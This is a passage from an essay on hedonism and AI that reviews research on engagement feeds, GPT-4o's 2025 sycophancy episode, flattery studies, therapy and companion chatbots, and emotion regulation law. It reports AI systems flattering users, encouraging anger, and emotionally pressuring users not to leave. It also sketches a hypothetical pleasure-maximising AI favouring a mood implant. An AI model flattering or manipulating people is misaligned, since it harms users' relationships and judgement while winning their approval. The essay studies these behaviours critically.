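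The experiment shows that a company can slightly change what many people write, without their noticing, by changing what they read. It is much weaker evidence about how they felt. A program that counts words finds a positive word in "I'm not happy", and people may match the tone of their friends' posts without sharing the mood. Kramer and colleagues replied that imitation alone can't explain why people wrote more positive words when negative posts were removed. But a feed with fewer complaints is probably more cheerful overall, and someone imitating its general tone would also write more positive words. The experiment lasted only a week and used the same crude filter for everyone, so it doesn't show how far a system could shift moods if it learned what cheers each person up.

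Facebook ran the test to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging, and it seems that they are. People who had positive posts removed from their feeds wrote 96.7 per cent as many words as their controls, and people who had negative posts removed wrote 99.7 per cent as many. A company that wants users to write more therefore has a reason to keep negative posts as well as positive ones.

The study became notorious because Facebook had not asked users whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and colleagues said that everyone had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its rules on human subjects did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), defended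 the decision to publish and noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the US government's rules for such research. He was still concerned that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. A hedonist about well-being can share that concern, but only as a point about how companies should treat people. If the users who were shown fewer negative posts really felt a little better, she has to say that the experiment was slightly good for them.

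### What engagement ranking selects

The platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, as ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains, so they want people to stay and see more advertisements. An engagement-based feed predicts how likely a user is to react to each post and puts the posts most likely to get a reaction at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues' *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

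Suppose an engagement feed scores each post by adding 10 times the chance of a reply to the chance that the reader looks at it for a long time (the 10 is invented). A feed ranked by feeling would instead predict how each post will change the reader's mood.

| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a long look | Engagement score | Change in mood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An insult to the reader's political party | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.30 | −2 |
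| A friend's wedding photograph | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | +3 |
| A short joke | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | +1 |

The engagement feed puts the insult first and the joke last, while a feed ranked by feeling puts the wedding first and the insult last. Platforms could also rank posts by what people say they want to see. This differs from ranking by feeling because someone may want to read about an earthquake even though it will sadden her. Researchers have mostly compared engagement ranking with ranking by stated preference or by time, so the evidence about ranking by feeling is indirect.

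Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and rated how each tweet made them feel. The researchers had expected the algorithm's choices to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform would want its users to come back in a good mood. It was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed. Compared with the recent tweets, the algorithm's choices made readers feel more of everything:

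| Feeling in the reader | Difference (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| Anger | +0.27 |
| Happiness | +0.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.09 |

People said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only very slightly more than the most recent ones (0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site. They stayed longer for tweets they hardly preferred, much as a rat may keep pressing a lever for electric current it doesn't enjoy, though the feed's effect is far weaker.

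The researchers also re-sorted about twenty tweets per person by what that person said they wanted to see. The new top ten made readers happier, and less angry, sad and anxious, than the ten Twitter had chosen. It is less clear that the new selection improved their view of the world. Most of the improvement in political tone came from dropping tweets by opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Participants rated tweets one at a time, on a single occasion, so the study did not measure their mood over a longer period, such as a month.

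Researchers have since tried to build better feeds from what people say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who were first interviewed about their tastes approved of 56 per cent of the posts in the resulting feed and disapproved of 22 per cent, compared with 50 and 28 per cent for the baseline. They also rated every feed lower than participants who had not been interviewed did, perhaps because they had thought harder about what they wanted. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources but engaged with them no more than with others. Feeds built from their stated preferences had less in common with the engagement-based feed than a random feed did.

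None of this shows that a better feed would make people's lives more pleasant. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes the longest test so far, a field experiment with 9,386 desktop users. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension either gave users one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) or left their feeds unchanged. The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between parties, but people reported more bad experiences on social media, and the researchers found no effect on well-being. The rankings were meant to improve society rather than users' moods, so the experiment doesn't show what a feed designed for mood would do.

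### Leaving the platform

If feeds make people's days more pleasant, people should feel worse without them. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, the largest experiment of its kind. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers randomly chose 27 per cent of them and paid each $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. They paid the rest $25 each to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

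People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better on emotional state than the controls, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Instagram result is not statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the many outcomes they tested. The average psychological intervention in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect.

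These gains are small, but they are evidence against the view that heavy use proves enjoyment. They may also understate what people would gain by putting down their phones, because leavers spent most of the time saved from Facebook, and all of the time saved from Instagram, on other apps. On the other hand, everyone in the study was willing to leave for $25 a week, and people who loved the sites would presumably have asked for more. The weeks before a bitter election may also be an unusually good time to be away. Finally, participants had to recall their feelings over a month, which is a poor substitute for recording them at the time.

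### The thumbs-up in GPT-4o

Chatbot developers have a more direct signal than clicks. OpenAI's ChatGPT lets users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on those marks to the training of GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good grounds. OpenAI's training score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company believes that the April changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

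An invented example shows how a small change of weights can do this. Suppose the rejected writer asks about her story. The main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users' thumbs ratings score the honest one 4 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6, and training pushes the model towards flattery in similar conversations.

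OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users and release the update.

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT soon praised almost any idea uncritically, however impractical or harmful, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Free users got the old version back before paying ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints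 about tone* (2025).

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" in his own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. In a longer, franker account three days later, OpenAI admitted that the model had also fuelled users' anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to its testers' judgement.

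When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many people protested that they had lost a warm companion and that its replacement was cold. The company restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Anderson and colleagues observe that users complained both when the assistant was too affirming and when it became cold.

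The people who protested in August wanted GPT-4o back, but the version they missed was not the extremely flattering one from April, which had lasted only a few days. Wanting it back doesn't show that they had felt better for using it, and the same was true of Portenoy's patient when she demanded her stimulator. Some of them plainly had enjoyed it, though, and a hedonist should count their distress at losing it as a real harm of the withdrawal.

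### Flattery and unrepaired quarrels

The best evidence on what flattery does to users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first measured how common flattery is by giving 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. Developers have released many models since then, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

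Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect on users. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things. The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored.

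| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair a real quarrel fell by about 10 per cent. These judgements did not differ significantly according to whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants thought a person had written it. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. One likely reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

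The flattered participants nevertheless rated the replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. Some called it "objective" or "honest". A developer who trained a model on those ratings would get more flattery. The participants also don't meet Mill's standard for competent judges, because each saw only one kind of reply and so could not compare the two.

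Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, because they found that people often took neutral replies as support. Criticism may therefore have caused part of the gap by making people more contrite. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault, so some of the flattered participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers also recorded what people intended to do after one conversation, which is weaker evidence than what they later did.

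### Pleasure or approval

Flattery probably does please people. On Feldman's theory, a user who is told she was in the right and is pleased about having been so gets attitudinal pleasure from it, even if she was in the wrong. But Cheng and colleagues asked participants about quality, trust and returning, not how they felt. A thumbs-up shows approval of an answer, and people can approve of answers they don't enjoy. A programmer may be grateful to learn that her work contains a serious mistake and still feel dreadful about it all afternoon.

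I think feeds maximise attention and assistants maximise approval, and both produce pleasure only when it happens to accompany attention or approval. Twitter's engagement feed increased users' anger more than their happiness. The April version of GPT-4o encouraged its users' anger as readily as their vanity. A machine built to maximise pleasure would not provoke or encourage anger unless people enjoyed it, which they sometimes do.

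The gap widens with time, because the user rates the conversation when it ends. Suppose the writer has quarrelled with her friend, and flattery gives her pleasure of intensity 3 for half an hour, or 1.5 points. If the quarrel lasts, she will lose an hour of the friend's company, worth 1 point, on each of the next 30 days. If flattery lowers the chance of a reconciliation by just 10 percentage points, she loses an expected 3 points, twice what she gained. Her thumbs-up reflects the 1.5 points but not the 3. Even a quantitative hedonist can therefore condemn this kind of training without saying that truth or friendship is good in itself. That objection doesn't apply when flattery doesn't reduce later pleasure, as it might not if the friend had already moved abroad and forgotten the writer.

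Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode trained and tested on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. They admit that this requires following up with users, and that such outcomes are slow, sparse and hard to turn into a training signal. Regret and progress are not pleasure, so a hedonist would want the company to ask people how they had felt over the following weeks. Their answers would be a much better proxy for pleasure than a thumbs-up, but Powell's objection to Hibbard would apply again, because training would favour whatever made people report feeling good, including changes to the people themselves.

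## Companion and therapy chatbots, from 2017

Some chatbots exist mainly to change how people feel, whereas a general assistant such as ChatGPT affects people's moods while helping them with something else. Developers build therapy chatbots to relieve distress, and companion chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies that sell companions also profit from holding users' attention, and users may become so attached to any chatbot that they miss it when it is gone. Relief, attention and attachment don't always go together. A hedonist values the relief of distress for its own sake, but cares about attention and attachment only for the pleasure and pain they bring.

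### Relief from distress

Woebot, which appeared in 2017, offered short daily chats based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question the thoughts that make them miserable. It followed rules and scripts rather than composing its own replies as ChatGPT does. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* reports the first trial, in which 70 students with symptoms of depression and anxiety either used Woebot for two weeks or received only written information. Depression fell more among Woebot users. A 2025 review of 14 studies, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, puts the difference at about 0.44 standard deviations, so the average Woebot user was less depressed afterwards than roughly two-thirds of the comparison group. The two groups did not differ significantly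 in anxiety.

The students rated their depression on a questionnaire that asks how often, in the past two weeks, they were bothered by problems such as low mood, poor sleep and little pleasure in doing things. For a hedonist, that is a fairly good proxy for well-being, although it relies on memory. The trial itself is weaker evidence, because with 70 people the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate. The students also knew which treatment they had, and those given something to read had less reason to expect to feel better than those given a chatbot. The review found that later chatbots of this type also reduced depression in the short term, while the results for anxiety were mixed. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* notes that Woebot's makers have since withdrawn the app.

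Therabot, from Dartmouth College, composes its own replies. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), with 210 participants who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and the others went on a waiting list. Scores on the depression questionnaire, which run from 0 to 27, fell by about 6 points with Therabot and by less than 3 on the waiting list. The difference was about 0.85 standard deviations, nearly twice the figure for Woebot.

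Therabot may not be twice as good, though, because the comparison groups differed. People on a waiting list get no treatment, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect treatment soon. Comparison with a waiting list also can't show whether the therapy caused the improvement or whether any friendly, patient chatbot would have helped as much. Researchers have begun to run trials that could answer this. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 185 adults among a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and a group that only filled in questionnaires. In *Safety and User Experience*, 160 American adults used either the scripted Woebot or a version with generated replies for two weeks, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. Both are pilot studies with 60 to 80 people in each group, and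 a trial needs almost 400 per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

These results are the most encouraging for the hope that a machine can make lives more pleasant, because the people in the trials were in pain and afterwards reported less of it. They don't show that a chatbot can raise the mood of someone who is already well, and the trials lasted weeks, so they provide little evidence about whether the relief persists.

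### Keeping people from leaving

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and in-app purchases, so they gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In the three sets of conversations it examines, between 11 and 23 per cent included a farewell, and in long conversations the share could exceed half.

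The researchers then sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz and 13.5 per cent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support mental health, never did this. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies suggested that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer or hinted at something interesting still to come. Of the manipulative replies, 13 per cent described holding the user back by force.

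The audit shows what users are likely to encounter, but it does not show that the companies planned it. On three of the apps, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some of these were probably written for melodramatic role-play, where a polite farewell would be out of character. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might also produce such lines without anyone asking for them. Companies can avoid these lines, as Flourish did.

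De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five messages based on the apps. Participants could end the conversation at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
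| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| There is one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but that figure applies only to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose at most about sixfold.

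The participants also rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Those who stayed to hear the "one more thing" were curious. Other manipulative replies tended to make people angry, and anger led them to write more but not to stay longer, which fits people sending a retort and then leaving. Of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

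The enjoyment questions were about whether it would be fun to continue, so they measured the pleasure people expected, not what they felt during the extra minute and a half. Some may have enjoyed that time. Still, this is good evidence that people will stay without expecting to enjoy themselves, like Robert Heath's patient who kept pressing his button to reach a memory he never recalled.

Losing a minute and a half on one evening is trivial, but if the trick kept working, someone who said goodbye once a day would lose about eight hours a year. Whether that made her life worse would depend on what she would otherwise have done with the time. De Freitas and colleagues also asked 1,137 people to read one of the exchanges and say how they would react. Begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, but the promise of one more thing did neither.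 The tactic that held people longest was the one they resented least, so a company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

### Warmth in graded doses

Jessie's users had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so the experiment could not show how people become attached to one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They wanted to vary how much a chatbot seeks a relationship with users by joking, expressing emotions, confiding in them, claiming its own experiences and showing that it is invested in them. Here, "warm" describes a chatbot that does this a lot and "cold" describes one that avoids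 it.

The simplest method would be to instruct the model in words to be friendly. But users can undo such an instruction by asking for a different tone, and "fairly friendly" is not a precise dose. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that transform them step by step. The researchers took about 16,000 training examples, each of which paired a warm reply with a cold one, and used them to train a further list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely. The dose is the number λ in

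new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector.

Suppose the activations are (2, 5, 1) and the vector is (1, −2, 0.4). With λ = 0.5, the model continues its calculation from (2.5, 4, 1.2), and with λ = −1 it continues from (1, 7, 0.6). At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Real activations contain thousands of numbers.

The researchers applied this method to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal numbers anyone can download and change, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily warmer as the dose rose, while its replies remained coherent. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the warmth of models given only verbal instructions changed by about 4. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and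 found that newer ones were warmer. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at a dose of 0.28.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census in age, gender and race. Each person talked with a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the model stayed at the same dose throughout. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or debated government policy, and whether the model could use summaries of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

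The table compares people who used a warm model (a dose of 0.5 or 1) with people who used a cold one (−0.5 or −1). The ratings run from 0 to 100, and health is measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful | no significant difference |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
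| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feeling that the AI understands | +10.3 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 |
| Social health after four weeks | no significant difference |

Over 19 further sessions, the warm models' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points to about 4 because people tired of them and got used to the cold ones. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. Ratings of helpfulness hardly changed, so people were adapting to the models' charm rather than their usefulness. Developers who train a model on people's reactions to single conversations would therefore give it more warmth than people want after a month.

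People liked the model best, and became most attached to it, at a warmth dose of 0.5, while the warmest setting put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues compare this reaction to the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human.

The lift in mood faded too. Mood after talking to a warm model declined by 0.12 points per session, while the 0.04-point decline with a cold model was not statistically significant. If both declines were steady, the warm model's advantage would have shrunk from a little over 3 points to a little under 2, leaving a small benefit. If a lift of 2.5 points lasted an hour after each of 20 conversations, it would raise average mood over the roughly 480 waking hours in a month by about a tenth of a point, which is too little for a questionnaire to detect. A hedonist can therefore accept that the pleasure was real and not be surprised that the participants'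 health was no better.

The researchers measured health by combining standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The results exclude any sizeable effect of warmth. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold chatbots lay between −0.05 and +0.05 standard deviations, far smaller than the effects in the therapy trials. People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues think this may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm, because people who talked about themselves for a month did about as well as those who had only one conversation, while the policy debaters did a little better. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

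### Missing the chatbot

Participants grew more attached to the chatbot even as its appeal faded. Every Friday, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were finished. The ratings rose by about 1.9 points a week in all groups, and faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Their feeling that it understood them declined, most quickly with the warmest models. People who had used a warm model also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher out of 100.

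At the end, the researchers told participants that the model's servers were about to shut down, and participants could finish at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to it. Forty-four per cent said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, so politeness probably does not explain all of the goodbyes. But warm and cold models got goodbyes at similar rates overall, so the habit of talking every day may have mattered as much as the model's manner.

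Kirk and colleagues read these results as a separation of liking from wanting, as in addiction. They classified people by whether their ratings of the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45 per cent of people, while for 23 per cent sadness rose but ratings fell. They estimate that for every 23 people who have a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern of rising sadness and falling ratings. The estimate is one in every 11 if the warm chatbot also discusses personal matters and the cold one discusses only politics.

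These figures are a warning sign, but they don't establish addiction. The classification depended on the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point could count as a case. Sadness at parting is also a loose measure of wanting, because people can be sad to leave someone or something they still like. For a hedonist, the sadness directly lowers well-being because it is a pain. A companion that gives a small, shrinking pleasure each day and a growing pain when it goes is therefore worse for its user than the first week suggests.

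The trial has other limits. Its ten-minute conversations were short compared with the hours that some people spend with companions, and participants were paid to keep coming, so it can't show how much warmth makes people use a chatbot when they are free to stop. The participants were ordinary adults, and lonely or ill people may react differently. The model was much smaller than the leading ones. Warmth also increased sycophancy. The share of flattering answers on a standard test rose from 37 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery. Everyone talked to some chatbot, so comparing warm and cold ones doesn't show the effect of using a chatbot rather than none.

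Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that attachment can be harmful even when people feel fine. They say that a user invests real feeling in a system that has nothing at stake, and that a companion who is never difficult may leave her less able to put up with friends who are. They also count it as a harm if a system gradually reshapes a person's emotions until they no longer reflect her history, whether or not she recognises the harm. A hedonist can agree about the friends, because losing them would reduce the user's pleasure and theirs, but can count the reshaping as a harm only if it reduces pleasure, as with the man whom a device made to love paper clips.

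### Advice and daily use

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, an overlapping team (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) had 2,302 British adults each have one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said that they had followed the advice, and the rate was no lower when the advice had serious consequences. However, 60 per cent of the control group also reported following advice, so the figure partly reflects how readily people say yes.

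Following the advice did not make them happier. Talking about problems briefly lowered people's well-being, and at the follow-up they were doing no better or worse than people who had talked about hobbies. People whose model had details about them followed its advice a little more often (78 per cent against 74) and reported somewhat higher well-being than those whose model had none. Kirk and colleagues found no such benefit from a model's memory of earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, so people may be more discriminating than the 75 per cent suggests.

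OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which they asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, they reported that people using the voices were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text, but that this advantage disappeared with heavy use. They dropped this finding from the revised abstract, which reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

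After revision, the study still found that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers allowed for how they had started. This may be because people whose month is going badly talk to a chatbot for longer, and OpenAI calls these findings correlations that do not establish a cause. Fang, one of the researchers, gave the same warning, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, and pointed out that no group went without a chatbot. The average participant also used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, so the study had few heavy users.

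The therapy trials and these general trials don't contradict each other, because they involved different people and different comparisons. In the therapy trials, a structured programme relieved depressed people more than a leaflet or a waiting list did. Warmth, voices and advice had no measurable effect on the lasting well-being of ordinary adults in the general trials, which compared chatbots with one another.

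### The law on steering emotions

Legislators have targeted manipulation, dependence and danger in chatbots, and no law requires a chatbot to make its users happy or forbids it from doing so. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Systems that infer emotions at work or in schools are banned too, except for medical or safety reasons.

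Influencing emotions is therefore legal in the EU if no significant harm is likely. A companion chatbot that begs a user to stay is plausibly manipulative, but losing half a minute is hard to call a significant harm. Months of dependence would make a stronger case, but someone would have to show that the tactic caused it, and no one can show that from the research so far.

China's rules on human-like AI services address dependence more directly. They took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba were to disable humanlike custom agents before that date. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use,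 and it prohibited providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave. A rule like that last one would cover Jessie's replies without proof that they caused harm.

California and New York were among the first American states to regulate companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, and to remind users at the start and at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires such a procedure. If users could mistake the chatbot for a person, operators in California must tell them that it is AI. They must also give known minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An early version of the California bill would also have required operators to take steps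 to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

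## What an AI would do under each version of hedonism

Suppose the writer's quarrel with her friend has never healed, and she is now lonely. An AI system whose only goal is her well-being can give her one of three things:

- (A) a companion chatbot that flatters her
- (B) honest help in mending the friendship
- (C) a brain implant that lifts her mood

Each day gets a score for how pleasant it is on the whole, with 0 as neutral. All the scores are invented.

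The companion gives her 5 points a day for ten days, then 4, 3, 2 and 1 for ten days each, and then nothing. Its appeal fades, as that of warm chatbots did in the month-long trial. Mending the friendship takes away 2 points a day for 20 days, while the two women go over what went wrong, and then adds 1 point a day. The implant, which is hypothetical, holds her mood at +8, and she never gets used to it.

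| Total after | A: companion | B: friendship | C: implant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 5 | −2 | 8 |
| 30 days | 120 | −30 | 240 |
| 1 year | 150 | 305 | 2,920 |

If the AI can offer only the companion or the friendship, its choice depends on how far ahead it looks. It chooses the flattering companion over a day, a month, or even six months, when the companion still leads by 150 to 120. The friendship catches up on day 210, so a developer who wanted the AI to choose it would have to make the AI count at least seven months of consequences.

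The implant is ahead on the first day, and its lead over the friendship grows by 7 points every day after the twentieth, so a longer horizon doesn't help the friendship. Even if the friendship brought +4 a day from then on instead of +1, it would total 1,340 points in the year, less than half the implant's total. It would have to bring about 8.6 a day to match the implant.

The AI could also fit the implant and mend the friendship, but mending it would add nothing to her total because the implant keeps her mood at +8 whatever happens. A quantitative hedonist could recommend mending the friendship only for the friend's sake or in case the implant failed.

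### The same choice under other versions

Mill would rank the pleasures by the preference of almost everyone who has experienced both. People who have had both a flattering chatbot and a real friend would probably choose the friend, even if the friendship brought some discontent. If their preference means that each point of pleasure from friendship counts q times, a year of the friendship is worth −40 + 345q, which is better than the implant only if q is more than about 8.6. On the strict reading of Mill, the friendship is better however much pleasure the implant gives.

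Finding someone who could judge the implant would be hard, though. While it is on, a woman feels equally good whether or not her friend rings, so she can't compare the two pleasures. After her doctors switch it off, she may crave it, as Portenoy's patient craved her stimulator. Researchers would have to wait until former users could enjoy their friends again and then ask which pleasure they preferred. If almost all of them calmly asked for the implant back, its pleasure would be the higher one by Mill's test.

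An attitudinal hedonist counts propositional pleasure, which is being pleased that something is so. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that a hedonist can count this, sensory pleasure or both. If only propositional pleasure counts, the companion still scores 150 points, because the writer is pleased that someone admires her, whether or not anyone does. The friendship still scores 305. The implant may score nothing, because a good mood about nothing in particular isn't an attitude. This seems to give the attitudinal hedonist a principled objection to the implant.

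But the writer may be truly and greatly pleased that the implant works, since she was miserable and now feels wonderful. She can be pleased about it for its own sake, so Feldman's rule against counting pleasure in mere means doesn't exclude this. If she is pleased with strength 8 all day, the implant is worth 2,920 points again. A hedonist who counts both kinds of pleasure might have to value it at twice that. An AI built on this theory would only have to make sure that she stayed pleased about the implant.

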